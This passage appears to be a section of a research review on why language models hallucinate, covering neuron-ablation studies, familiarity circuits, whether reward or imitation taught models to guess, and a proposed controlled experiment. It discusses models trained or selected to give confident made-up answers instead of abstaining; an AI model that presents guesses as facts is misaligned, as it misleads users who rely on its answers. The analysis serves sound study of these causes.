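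Compliance generally rose with the factor, with an average slope of about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit, raising the factor from 0 to 3 added about 9 points for the smaller models and 7 for the larger ones. There were exceptions, such as Gemma-3-4B, which gave in to objections more often at first but less often as the factor kept rising.

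This is some evidence that the neurons affect compliance, since general damage would probably not push behaviour in opposite directions when the neurons are suppressed and amplified. But Gao and colleagues report a random-neuron control only for the probes, not for the scaling. Also, none of the four tests measures how often a model invents an answer to an ordinary question, and a model that follows a supplied text may be doing what the user wants.

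### Does switching the neurons off reduce errors?

Four studies from 2026 tested whether similar neurons affect factual accuracy. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (April 2026) reported almost no effect. They selected neurons separately for six kinds of task, from trivia to legal questions and code, and scaled their activations in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Switching the neurons off raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points ($p = 0.316$), and tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 points. Scaling random neurons had no measurable effect.

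With 200 questions per task and model, a change of 0.19 points is about 7 answers out of 3,600. The neurons still predicted errors well on the kind of task from which Vaddi and Vaddi had selected them, with an average AUROC of 0.783, but the average was only 0.563 when they applied a probe to a different kind of task. They also counted it as hallucination when a model misjudged the sentiment of a financial sentence or failed to spot a vulnerability in code, and neither error is much like inventing a birthday. The poor transfer may therefore partly reflect differences between the tasks.

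In July 2026, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and control (*Readable but Not Controllable*). They tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of medical questions. Their best probes reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86, but probes built on 500 random neurons from the same layer were nearly as good, because the information was spread so widely that almost any few hundred neurons carried it.

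When Vankadaru and colleagues changed selected neurons, their measure of the model's output moved by 0.012, compared with 0.008 when they changed random ones. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant advantage for the targeted change. Some of these comparisons had little chance of detecting one because they included few errors. For example, Llama made only 89 errors on one set of 4,992 questions, and the intervention was tested on a fifth of each set, which would contain about 18 errors. The researchers also changed only one layer at a time, so other layers could have compensated.

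In April 2026, Chen, Quan and colleagues reported larger effects in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to list computer science papers from memory, then checked each part of each reference against a database and the web. For each part, they selected between 30 and 224 of the model's 1.77 million neurons and scaled them. They call this activation patching, though that term usually means copying activations from one run of a model into another. The table shows the percentage of correct entries. The DOI is a paper's permanent identifier.

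| Part of the reference | No change | Its own neurons off | Its own neurons × 4 | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

With the selected neurons switched off, the model got more titles and authors right, about as many DOIs, and fewer years and venues. Each condition used about 100 references, so the gain in titles amounts to six or seven references and could easily be due to chance. The model also wrote a new list each time, so it may have chosen better-known papers, which are easier to cite correctly, without recalling any particular paper better.

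The advantage over random neurons ($p = 0.062$) comes largely from the control, where switching off random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points. The targeted change raised it by only 6.5 points. Quadrupling the title neurons damaged almost everything, including the author names, none of which were correct. Chen and colleagues did not try quadrupling random neurons, which might do the same damage.

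In their September replication, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) selected only nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, compared with roughly 35 in the original study. Switching off the nine neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% ($p < 0.001$). If these neurons caused false answers and suppressing them restored the right ones, accuracy should have risen.

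Switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%. Out of 500 questions, the model gave 12 fewer correct answers after the targeted change and 7 fewer after the random one. The significance test compares the targeted change with the unmodified model, not with the random control, so it doesn't establish that the selected neurons had a larger effect than random ones. In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, the targeted change lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, while switching off random neurons raised it to 50.4%. Cavus and colleagues interpret the results as confirming causal control, but they say they have not ruled out a general loss of ability.

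### Why the follow-ups disagree

The studies differ in what they counted as an error, how many neurons they changed and what they compared the change with.

| Study | Errors or behaviour measured | Neurons changed | Random control for the intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Compliance with false, misleading or harmful prompts | Up to 0.035% of the total | None reported | Compliance generally rose with activation |
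| Vaddi and Vaddi | Wrong answers, including classifications | Under 0.1% of the total | Yes | Almost no change |
| Chen and colleagues | Wrong entries in references | 30 to 224 | For switching off only | Gains for titles and authors, losses for years and venues |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Wrong answers to medical questions | Selected neurons in one layer | Yes | No reliable advantage over random neurons |
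| Cavus and colleagues | Answers that were wrong or declined | 9 and 7 | Yes, same layers | Accuracy fell slightly |

Redundancy may explain some of the weak effects. When two neurons' activations rise and fall together, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and discard the other somewhat arbitrarily. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma, across three question sets, were strongly correlated with neurons they had not selected. If an experimenter switches off one neuron, the neurons correlated with it may still produce the same effect. So a null result for a few neurons doesn't show that the wider pattern has no effect.

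A more serious problem is that these follow-ups don't separate false answers from abstentions. Scaling neurons up or down can't give a model a birthday it never learned. If H-Neurons make a model willing to guess, switching them off should turn some false answers into "I don't know" and leave the number of right answers about the same. Accuracy wouldn't reflect that change. In the September replication, a model that became more cautious might even look worse, because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect. The fake-citation study required an entry for every part of every reference, which left little room to abstain.

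The follow-ups therefore count against the idea that switching off a few neurons makes models more accurate. They provide much less evidence about whether those neurons affect the choice between guessing and abstaining, which the reward account is meant to explain.

### A familiar name can switch off "I can't answer"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) looked more directly at the choice between answering and declining. It examined features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that seem to stand for something recognisable. The paper found that the model declined factual questions by default. When a question concerned a familiar person or thing, "known entity" features suppressed that default and the model answered.

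IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test of the circuit using an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude at first declined to answer a question about him, but began to make things up when the researchers artificially activated signals of familiarity. They hadn't given the model any facts about Batkin, so the change affected whether it answered, not what information it had.

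The circuit can also misfire without any intervention. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that a model may recognise a name but lack the fact the user wants. Recognition then switches off the default, and the model invents an answer. For example, a model may recognise Kalai's name from his papers but lack his birthday. If DeepSeek-V3 has a similar circuit, this could explain why it gave dates instead of abstaining, but Anthropic studied Claude.

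*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found related patterns in an open model's activations. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few patterns selected from a large set. Some patterns responded to people or films the model could recall facts about, and others to ones it couldn't. Changing these patterns made the model refuse questions about known people or films, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

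*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small test posted on a forum, adds an example of a model recognising a subject but being wrong about it. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing its entity-recognition features still had an effect.

This circuit best fits a combination of missing knowledge and poor self-knowledge. The model lacks the fact but treats a familiar name as a sign that it has the fact. Random sampling plays little part in this explanation, because familiarity affects the probabilities before the software draws a token.

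The finding counts against the simplest version of the reward account, in which training teaches a model to answer everything. A model trained that way should not decline by default. But reward could still have influenced how much familiarity is needed to override the default, and the circuit in the finished model doesn't show whether it did. For example, if a developer rewarded right answers and never penalised wrong ones, a vaguely familiar name might be enough to switch the circuit off.

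### Signals that exist before post-training

Gao and colleagues argue that H-Neurons originate in pretraining. They applied probes trained on post-trained models, without retraining, to the matching base models. To make the base models answer questions, they ended each prompt with "Answer:" and stopped generation at the first new line. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance for all six models on three question sets, with AUROCs above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

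Gao and colleagues also measured how much post-training had changed each neuron's weights, and ranked the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). A typical group of neurons would average about 0.5. The H-Neurons in Mistral-Small averaged 0.97, so post-training had changed them less than nearly all the other neurons. The averages for the Gemma and Llama models were above 0.58, which may be only slightly higher than for ordinary neurons.

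The transfer result is good evidence that post-training didn't create the signal from nothing. This is expected if the signal tracks knowledge, since base models learn most of their facts in pretraining and already get some questions right and others wrong. Reward may still have changed how the model uses the signal, because later layers can respond differently to a neuron whose own weights haven't changed. The comparison of weights also left out the gate weights, which help determine how strongly each neuron activates.

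The entity-recognition features show how this can happen. Cavus and colleagues note that Ferrando and colleagues identified the mechanism in a base model and found that it also affected a chat model's behaviour. Base models have little need to refuse, so pretraining seems to have supplied a signal of familiarity, and post-training seems to have connected it to refusals. A reward that discouraged abstaining could weaken that connection without changing the signal.

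The errors can also predate post-training. Chen and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on lists of 15 references. The base model got 32.5% of titles right and the post-trained model 34.4%. The shares of fully correct references were 2.3% and 3.1%, respectively. Post-training evidently wasn't necessary for the false citations, at least when the prompt required a complete reference. We can't tell from this comparison whether post-training made the model less willing to say that it couldn't remember a reference.

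Gao and colleagues attribute H-Neurons to next-word prediction, which they describe as rewarding fluent text whether or not it is true. They have no comparison that could test this, because all their base models learned by next-word prediction.

### What an effect of reward might look like

The reward account makes a more specific prediction about the inside of a model. Let $k$ be a signal that is 1 when the model has learned a fact and 0 when it hasn't, and suppose that

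$$P(\text{answer}) = \sigma(a + bk).$$

Here $a$ is the general tendency to answer and $b$ is the influence of the knowledge signal. With $a=-2$ and $b=4$, the model answers 88% of questions about facts it has learned and 12% of the others. If training raises $a$ to 2 and changes nothing else, the model answers nearly all questions about learned facts and 88% of the others. It has learned to guess, although neither the facts it has learned nor the clarity of its knowledge signal has changed.

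Other causes would affect these quantities differently. Teaching the model the missing facts would raise $k$ for those questions and leave $a$ unchanged. If training instead damaged the model's ability to recognize what it knows, $k$ would no longer separate known facts from unknown ones, or $b$ would shrink.

Experimenters could check this by training two copies of one model with different scoring, then using a probe to compare their knowledge signals and counting how often each copy answers at a given signal strength. They could also copy the signal's activations from one model into the other. If the signal works the same way in both models and they still differ in guessing after the swap, the difference probably comes from how they use the signal. The comparison doesn't depend on the exact form of the simple formula, which real networks are unlikely to follow.

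Even this result would favour the reward explanation only if the two copies were trained identically except for the scoring. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always contain an answer could also raise $a$, as it apparently did in the KARL experiments, where such fine-tuning alone stopped both models from abstaining. Taking the same measurements on a copy trained this way would show whether the two kinds of training have different effects inside the model.

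In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a new reward made Qwen3-8B abstain far more often, while its accuracy when forced to guess stayed about the same. This suggests that the reward changed the model's decision to answer but not its knowledge, though the researchers inferred both from its answers. Ferrando and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues each changed a familiarity signal inside a model and observed the effect on whether it answered. The next step would be to track that signal through a training run with a known reward, which neither experiment was designed to do.

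## Why outputs alone do not reveal the training cause

Reward and imitation can each teach a model to guess, as the KARL experiments showed for a single Qwen model. A simple construction shows that no set of questions, however well chosen, can reveal on its own which of the two taught a model to guess.

### Two models with the same answers

A researcher could take two copies of one base model and train copy A by reinforcement learning with binary grading until it answers every question, including questions about birthdays it never learned. The researcher could then sample A's answers to a huge number of questions and train copy B to imitate them, without ever giving B a score.

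Suppose that A gives response $y$ to some question with probability $a(y)$, and B gives it with probability $b(y)$. B's average penalty on A's answers is

$$-\sum_y a(y)\ln b(y) = H(a) + D(a\,\|\,b).$$

$H(a)$ is the entropy of A's answers, which doesn't depend on B. $D(a\,\|\,b)$ is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero when their probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. So imitation pushes B towards A's exact probabilities. If A answers June 60% of the time and July 40%, B imitates A best by giving the same answers at the same rates.

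Now suppose the training succeeds completely, so that both models give each response the same probability for every possible prompt. Any test that uses only outputs then has the same chance of each result for both models. This includes tests that state penalties in the prompt and tests that measure semantic entropy, calibration or confidence expressed in words. It also includes tests that change the temperature, because the probabilities of whole responses determine the probability of each next token. A tester given one of the two models at random will identify it correctly half the time, however many questions they ask.

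Because their training differed, the two models would need different fixes. Repeating A's training with a penalty for errors might stop it from guessing. B's training had no scores to change, so its developer would have to change the example answers.

The lower bound on base-model errors can't distinguish A from B either. Kalai and colleagues prove it for any language model, using only the probabilities the model assigns, so the bound is the same for both.

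The construction also works in reverse. To find the reward, *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) rearranges the earlier formula for the model $\pi$ that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z,$$

where $Z$ depends on the question but not on the response. We can put any imitation-trained model into this formula as $\pi$ and get a reward for which it would have been the ideal result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, uses the same relation.

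For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, answers wrongly 30% of the time and abstains 60% of the time. After imitation training, the figures are 24%, 72% and 4%. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives right and wrong answers the same reward, about 3.6 points more than "I don't know". Someone who relied on the formula would conclude that the developer had rewarded the model for answering, whether right or wrong, even though the training used no reward.

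The formula can also fail to detect a reward that was used in training. Binary grading on this question alone would make right answers more likely and leave the ratio of wrong answers to abstentions at one to two. But a network trained with binary grading on many questions could still reach 24%, 72% and 4% here, because learning to answer questions it knows can also make it answer more often when it doesn't know.

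### Does B inherit the reward?

One could reply that reward did cause B's guessing, but indirectly. B learned to guess from A's answers, and A guessed because of its reward. If the developer had penalised A's errors before collecting the answers, B would have learned to abstain more often.

That is a fair description of B, but it doesn't help a tester who has only B's answers, because the same answers could have come from a source with no reward in it. For example, quiz players told to fill in every blank could have written the training examples, and their answers could happen to have the same frequencies as A's. A model C that learned perfectly from these examples would have the same outputs as A and B, even though no developer had rewarded any model in its history.

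A claim about reward is useful only if it specifies the training run or decision in which the reward acted. A supporter of the reward account might say that the quiz players learned to guess from school exams, but if the account includes school marks, it no longer gives developers a reason to change how they score models.

### Imperfect copies

Real training would leave some differences between A and B. Suppose the average KL divergence is $D$ per answer. After $n$ independent questions, the best possible test identifies the model correctly with a probability of at most

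$$\frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{nD}{2}}.$$

If $D$ is 0.001, this limit is 61% after 100 questions and 85% after 1,000. So a large enough test might well detect the difference, especially with unusual prompts that B's training didn't cover.

Detecting a difference is not enough to identify its cause. The best possible test in this calculation requires knowing in advance how A and B each tend to answer. A tester with one commercial model and no information about its training has nothing to compare it with. Researchers could train many models with reward and many by imitation, then look for patterns that separate the two groups. Those patterns would be useful evidence if they also held for models from other developers, but the researchers would have learned them from models whose training they knew. They would also need such models to interpret internal differences, such as different weights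 in A and B, which can exist even when the outputs match.

Some of the differences would also be due to chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

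D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Such models can still behave differently on other data. For example, the researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees. The correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Similarly, two classifiers of retinal images were almost equally well calibrated on four camera types used in training but clearly differed on a fifth.

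These experiments tested particular systems and don't prove that all models behave this way. They also compared models that agree on one test, whereas A and B agree on every test. This is slightly encouraging for testers, because two models with equal accuracy on SimpleQA might still differ on more unusual questions. But before treating a difference as a sign of reward, researchers would need to show that it is larger than the difference between two reward-trained copies with different seeds.

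The closest parallel to A and B in the work by D'Amour and colleagues is a simulated epidemic. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of $b - 1/d$, where $b$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $d$ is how many days they stay infectious. A disease with $b=0.3$ and $d=10$ grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with $b=0.7$ and $d=2$, so early case counts can't distinguish them, however many we collect. Yet we calculate from the standard model that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first outbreak and under 5% at the peak of the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two diseases, and the equivalent of that study for a language model is a record of its training.

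### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Researchers have worked for decades on a related problem called inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal. The set of such rewards is large, a problem the paper called degeneracy.

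The extreme case is a constant reward, one that is the same for every action, because any behaviour is then optimal. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is no longer true if the training objective also favours randomness. The KL penalty has a similar effect in language models, because a constant reward would leave the model identical to its reference copy. So if reward changed the model, the reward can't have been constant.

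A guessing model is a more realistic example of degeneracy. Suppose it always maximises its expected score, and it answers a question when it has a 30% chance of being right. That fits binary grading, but it also fits any penalty for errors below about 0.43 points. If the model also answers when its chance is 1%, the penalty must be below about 0.01 points. Observing the model in more varied situations therefore narrows the range of possible penalties.

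*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data. An optimal policy that uses all the best actions determines the reward only up to changes that leave the same actions best. A policy that chooses at random, giving more valuable actions higher probabilities, reveals much more. If each response ends the conversation and we know how random the policy is, the paper's theorem implies that such a policy determines the reward for every response up to one constant per question, which corresponds to the $\beta\ln Z$ term above.

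Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also studied policies trained with a bonus for randomness. They show that observing behaviour under the same reward can help identify that reward if the behaviour is observed in sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors, which set how much later rewards count.

These results reduce the ambiguity about which reward a model was trained on, but they assume it was trained on one. Skalse and colleagues note as a limitation that their theorems apply only when the data came from the process that the learning algorithm assumes. B's answers did not come from such a process, but an algorithm that infers a reward from them will still return one.

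In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped the assumption that the agent pursues its reward well. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward into a policy. They prove that for any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

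An indifferent planner behaves the same way whatever its reward. B's training resembles one, because supervised fine-tuning produces the same model whatever reward we write down next to the training data.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. The indifferent planner with a reward of zero is about as simple as any pair that fits. So is a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for exactly what the agent does and 0 for everything else. Reversing the sign of that reward and having the planner seek the lowest one gives another pair that is about as simple. Their argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, and they admit that nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely.

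Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is also a reason not to infer the cause of a language model's behaviour from that behaviour alone. But they were concerned with humans, whose planning no one can inspect directly. Developers have the code, data and logs from their training runs, so they can check whether they used a reward and can identify the cause from evidence other than outputs.

Some researchers have tried to recover rewards from language models anyway. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) did this for models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, trained with human feedback. The better reconstructions separated toxic from non-toxic text much as the real reward model did. In a less successful case, seven reconstructed rewards performed similarly despite having different weights. *Learning from Failures* (2025) acknowledges that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour,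 but claims that adding failures to the learning objective provably narrows the range of possible rewards.

*IR³* (2026) compares a preference-trained model with a baseline. For each prompt, a network is given one response from the trained model and several from the baseline, and learns a score that distinguishes the trained model's response from the others. The paper acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same behaviour and doesn't aim to recover the exact one. If we applied this method to B instead of A, it would receive the same distribution of responses and fit the same reward, even though B never had a reward.

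A reconstruction like this might still predict how B will answer new questions. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. But it matters to someone who wants to know what would happen if the developer changed the scoring and retrained, since A would change and B would not.

### Why "what share is due to reward" has no single answer

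Even if training records show that reward made a model guess, we might still want to know how many of its false answers are due to reward and how many to missing knowledge. The table gives hypothetical error rates for four versions of one model.

| | Abstains when unsure | Guesses when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Fact known | 2% | 4% |
| Fact unknown | 10% | 90% |

The worst version lacks the facts and guesses, so it is wrong 90% of the time. Teaching it the facts lowers its error rate to 4%, a drop of 86 percentage points. Stopping it from guessing instead lowers the rate to 10%, a drop of 80 points. The two drops add up to 166 points, but the worst and best versions differ by only 88. Most of the errors happen only when the model both lacks the facts and guesses, so either change removes them, and the sum counts them twice.

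If we instead start from the best version and add one cause at a time, missing knowledge alone adds 8 points and guessing alone adds 2. The other 78 of the 88 points appear only when both causes are present.

Shapley averaging, a method from game theory, splits the total between the causes by averaging each one's contribution over the possible orders of removal. Removing the knowledge gap first eliminates 86 points, and removing guessing then eliminates 2. If we remove guessing first, that eliminates 80 points, and removing the knowledge gap then eliminates 8. The averages are 47 points for missing knowledge and 41 for guessing, which add up to 88.

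| What we want to know | Missing knowledge | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Points saved by removing only this cause | 86 | 80 |
| Points added by this cause alone | 8 | 2 |
| Shapley average | 47 | 41 |

A developer with time for one repair should look at the top row and the cost of each repair. The middle row would help a developer whose model knows its facts and abstains well, and who wants to know how much harm one lapse would do. Shapley averaging suits someone who needs shares that add up to the total, such as an auditor assigning responsibility. But treating both orders as equally relevant is a convention, and no single repair in the example saves 47 or 41 points.

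Teaching the model facts replaces errors with right answers, while stopping it from guessing mostly replaces them with "I don't know". The choice of cause therefore depends partly on whether we want to know why the model didn't give the true answer or why it didn't abstain.

The 80 points measure the effect of guessing, which need not come from reward. If B had these error rates, its guessing would account for the same 80 points, but its own reward would account for none of them. If example conversations had already taught a model to guess half the time when it lacked a fact, its error rate on such questions would be 50%, and a reward that made it guess every time would add only the remaining 40 points.

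### Changing a model and choosing between models

Choosing models by benchmark score can favour guessing without changing any model's weights. Suppose a developer trains ten models by imitation, each on slightly different conversations. All ten know 40% of the answers on a test, and their guesses about the rest are right 10% of the time. A model that abstains when unsure scores 40%, and one that guesses instead scores 46%. The developer releases the model with the highest score, which is one that guesses.

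The test explains why the developer released a model that guesses, but not how the model learned to guess, because the test didn't change its weights. Without the test, the developer might have released a different model, but this one would still guess.

The best-known illustration of the reward account involves this kind of selection. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a model that signals uncertainty and never hallucinates, and a similar model that always guesses when unsure. Binary grading gives the second model a higher score, but the example does not explain how that model came to guess. Their broader claim, that test scores shape which models people use, can also be true even if no score was ever used in training.

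Selection favours guessing more strongly when the candidates differ more in how often they guess. On a test with as many questions as SimpleQA, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 6-point gap between always guessing and always abstaining would be easy to detect. But a model that guesses on 10% more of the questions it doesn't know would gain only 0.6 points, which could be lost in random variation. Small advantages could still add up over many decisions about data and methods.

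A developer could train a model on its score or select a model for its score, and the two models could give identical answers. To find out whether selection mattered, outsiders would need the rejected candidates. If those candidates abstained as often as the released model, selection probably didn't increase guessing. Developers may also do both, by training with reward and then releasing the saved version that scored best.

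### When the measurement is wrong

Grading mistakes can create unintended incentives. If a model guesses a birthday at random eight times, the chance that an accurate grader rewards at least one guess is about 2%. If the grader wrongly accepts 5% of false answers, that chance rises to about a third, and training directly encourages the model to make things up. A 5% error rate would be high for birthdays, because dates are easy to check, but it is more plausible for long answers.

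At test time, the same grader would report a true error rate of 80% as 76%. This undercount would matter little if it affected all models equally. But if the grader misses more errors in long answers, a chat model that writes long answers could appear to make fewer errors than a base model that has the same knowledge but writes short ones.

Graders also need a rule for hedged answers. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5 what PGGB stands for. It answered that the letters could mean different things in different contexts, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. The researchers reasonably counted this as wrong, since the answer presents a made-up meaning as common. An answer like "I would guess 3 July" is harder to grade because it gives a specific date but labels it a guess.

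Suppose a model gives 20 right answers, 60 confident wrong ones and 20 abstentions. After new training, it gives the same answers but hedges half of the wrong ones. The number of hallucinations stays at 60 if the grader counts hedged errors as errors, but falls to 30 if it counts them as abstentions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple, and say that tests should ideally handle expressions such as "I would guess".

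Measuring stated confidence doesn't fully solve this problem. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues note that the error was above 70% for most models. But they argue that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right.

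The choice of questions can even change which cause looks larger. The invented error rates above treat every fact as unknown to the worst version. Suppose instead that the same model, which guesses when unsure, lacks only 20% of the facts on a test. Its error rate is

$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 21.2\%.$$

Teaching the model the missing facts lowers its error rate from 21.2% to 4%, a drop of 17.2 points. Stopping it from guessing lowers the rate to 3.6%, a drop of 17.6 points. Guessing now looks slightly more important than missing knowledge, although the four error rates are the same as before. With these rates, the two drops are equal when the model lacks a quarter of the facts, so a set of obscure questions would make missing knowledge look like the larger problem, and an easier set would point to guessing.

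### What outputs can rule out

Outputs can still refute a claim that is specific enough to predict them:

| Claim | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling caused this error | Greedy decoding gives the same wrong answer, and the right one isn't the most common meaning among many samples |
| The model never learned this fact | It reliably gives the right answer to other wordings, and the answer is hard to guess |
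| The model always answers | It abstains on some questions without any prompting |
| The model follows the best policy for binary grading | It abstains although it could have guessed |

Claude Opus 4.5's unprompted abstentions on SimpleQA, for instance, rule out the third claim for that model, but not the claim that reward made it guess more than it otherwise would have. Claude's answers can't show how often a differently trained version would abstain, so someone would have to train that version. To separate reward from the other two explanations, they would also have to vary what the model knows and how they sample its answers.

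## An experiment that varies knowledge, reward and sampling together

Researchers could vary knowledge, reward and sampling together in small models trained from scratch, because they would then know how often each fact appeared in the training text and what score each answer received. The experiment proposed below uses invented birthdays, five kinds of post-training and three decoding settings.

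### Invented people with countable facts

The pretraining text would mix ordinary English with biographies of 20,000 invented people. Each person would have 100 short biographies in different wordings. The birthday would appear in none of the biographies for a random quarter of the people, and in one, ten or all 100 for the rest. Another sentence would replace the birthday wherever it is left out.

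This makes every name equally familiar, whether or not the model has seen the person's birthday. If the text left some people out, the model might abstain just because it didn't recognise their names, as Claude did with the invented Michael Batkin. All four groups also share one text, so repeating some facts doesn't reduce the number of facts to learn, whereas it did in the experiments by Miao and Kearns.

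The birthdays are random, so blind guesses almost never succeed. Earlier work with invented people took similar care. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) gave 400 people unique professions, hobbies and salaries, and didn't round the salaries, so a model couldn't score by predicting that they ended in three zeros. It also presented each biography's four sentences in all 24 possible orders. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used three wordings for each of 39 kinds of relation.

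Post-training would use questions about half of the people, and the tests would use the other half. Otherwise a lucky guess about a missing birthday could earn a reward, and the model would learn the date during post-training.

### Five versions of each model

Each pretrained model would yield five versions:

- **Base:** no post-training. A few example questions in the prompt get it to answer.
- **Supervised:** imitates example responses, which give the date where the base model already gets it right and "I don't know" where it doesn't.
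- **Binary:** reinforcement learning with binary grading.
- **Penalty:** the same, except that a wrong answer scores −1.
- **Random:** the same, except that the software shuffles the binary grader's scores among the responses to each question.

The last three all start from the supervised version and train on the same questions for the same number of updates. They can't start from the base model because it might never abstain, as in the maths runs by Jha and colleagues, which would leave no abstentions to reinforce.

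A sixth version, trained on examples that always contain an answer, would be worth the extra work because it would show how much guessing imitation alone can produce. In the KARL experiments by Gao and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning of this kind ended abstention without any reward.

To avoid the collapse that Che and colleagues studied, the penalty version needs a mix of training questions on which answering everything does not lose points on average. Suppose the supervised model, when forced to answer, gets 0%, 20%, 80% and 98% of the birthdays right in the four groups. With equal numbers of questions from each group, its accuracy is 49.5%, and answering everything loses about 0.01 points per question. If only 10% of the questions are about missing birthdays and each of the other groups supplies 30%, accuracy rises to 59.4% and answering everything gains about 0.19 points per question.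 All three reinforcement-learning versions should use this second mix.

Every version then answers the test questions with greedy decoding, at temperature 0.7 and at temperature 1. Four levels of exposure, five versions and three decoding settings make 60 combinations. For each combination, the researchers record right answers, errors and abstentions separately, because a single average score would not show which of these had changed. With the penalty, a model that is right 45% of the time and wrong 55% scores −0.1, while one that abstains on every question scores 0. Che and colleagues point out that the training reward can therefore appear to improve while the model stops answering.

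### What each account predicts

The table gives the predictions of each account if it were the whole explanation.

| Change | Reward account | Knowledge-gap account | Decoding-noise account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday stated 100 times instead of never | The model still guesses whenever it doesn't know a date | Errors turn into right answers | Errors fall only as the true date gains probability |
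| Binary instead of random scores | Abstentions turn into errors | No change | No change with greedy decoding |
| Penalty instead of binary scores | Errors turn into abstentions | No change | No change with greedy decoding |
| Greedy decoding instead of temperature 1 | Errors remain | Errors remain | Errors turn into right answers |
| Exposure and scoring together | Binary scores add most errors where the birthday is missing | Scoring adds no errors at any exposure | Scoring adds no errors with greedy decoding |
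| Exposure and decoding together | Greedy decoding helps at no exposure | Greedy decoding helps at no exposure | Greedy decoding helps most where the true date leads narrowly |
| Scoring and decoding together | Binary scores add errors at every temperature | No effect of either | Greedy decoding helps less if training has already narrowed the answers |

If the binary and random versions guessed equally often about missing birthdays, that would be evidence against the reward account. But the researchers would first have to check that the training had worked, for example by confirming that binary grading raised accuracy on birthdays the model had seen. If the training had changed nothing, equal guessing wouldn't show whether reward matters.

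The knowledge-gap account would be weakened most if the model gave false dates about as often for birthdays stated 100 times as for birthdays never stated, even though it could give the frequent ones correctly when the question was reworded. The decoding-noise account would be weakened most if the model also got the same questions wrong under greedy decoding, and the true date was not the most common answer among repeated samples.

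The experiment seems more likely to find a mixture of causes than a single one. Binary grading might add many errors for missing birthdays and almost none for frequent ones, while greedy decoding might correct some errors about birthdays stated ten times. There would then be no unique way to divide the errors among the causes by percentage, as the hypothetical error rates in the previous section showed, but the experiment would show where each cause matters.

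### Why one version gets random scores

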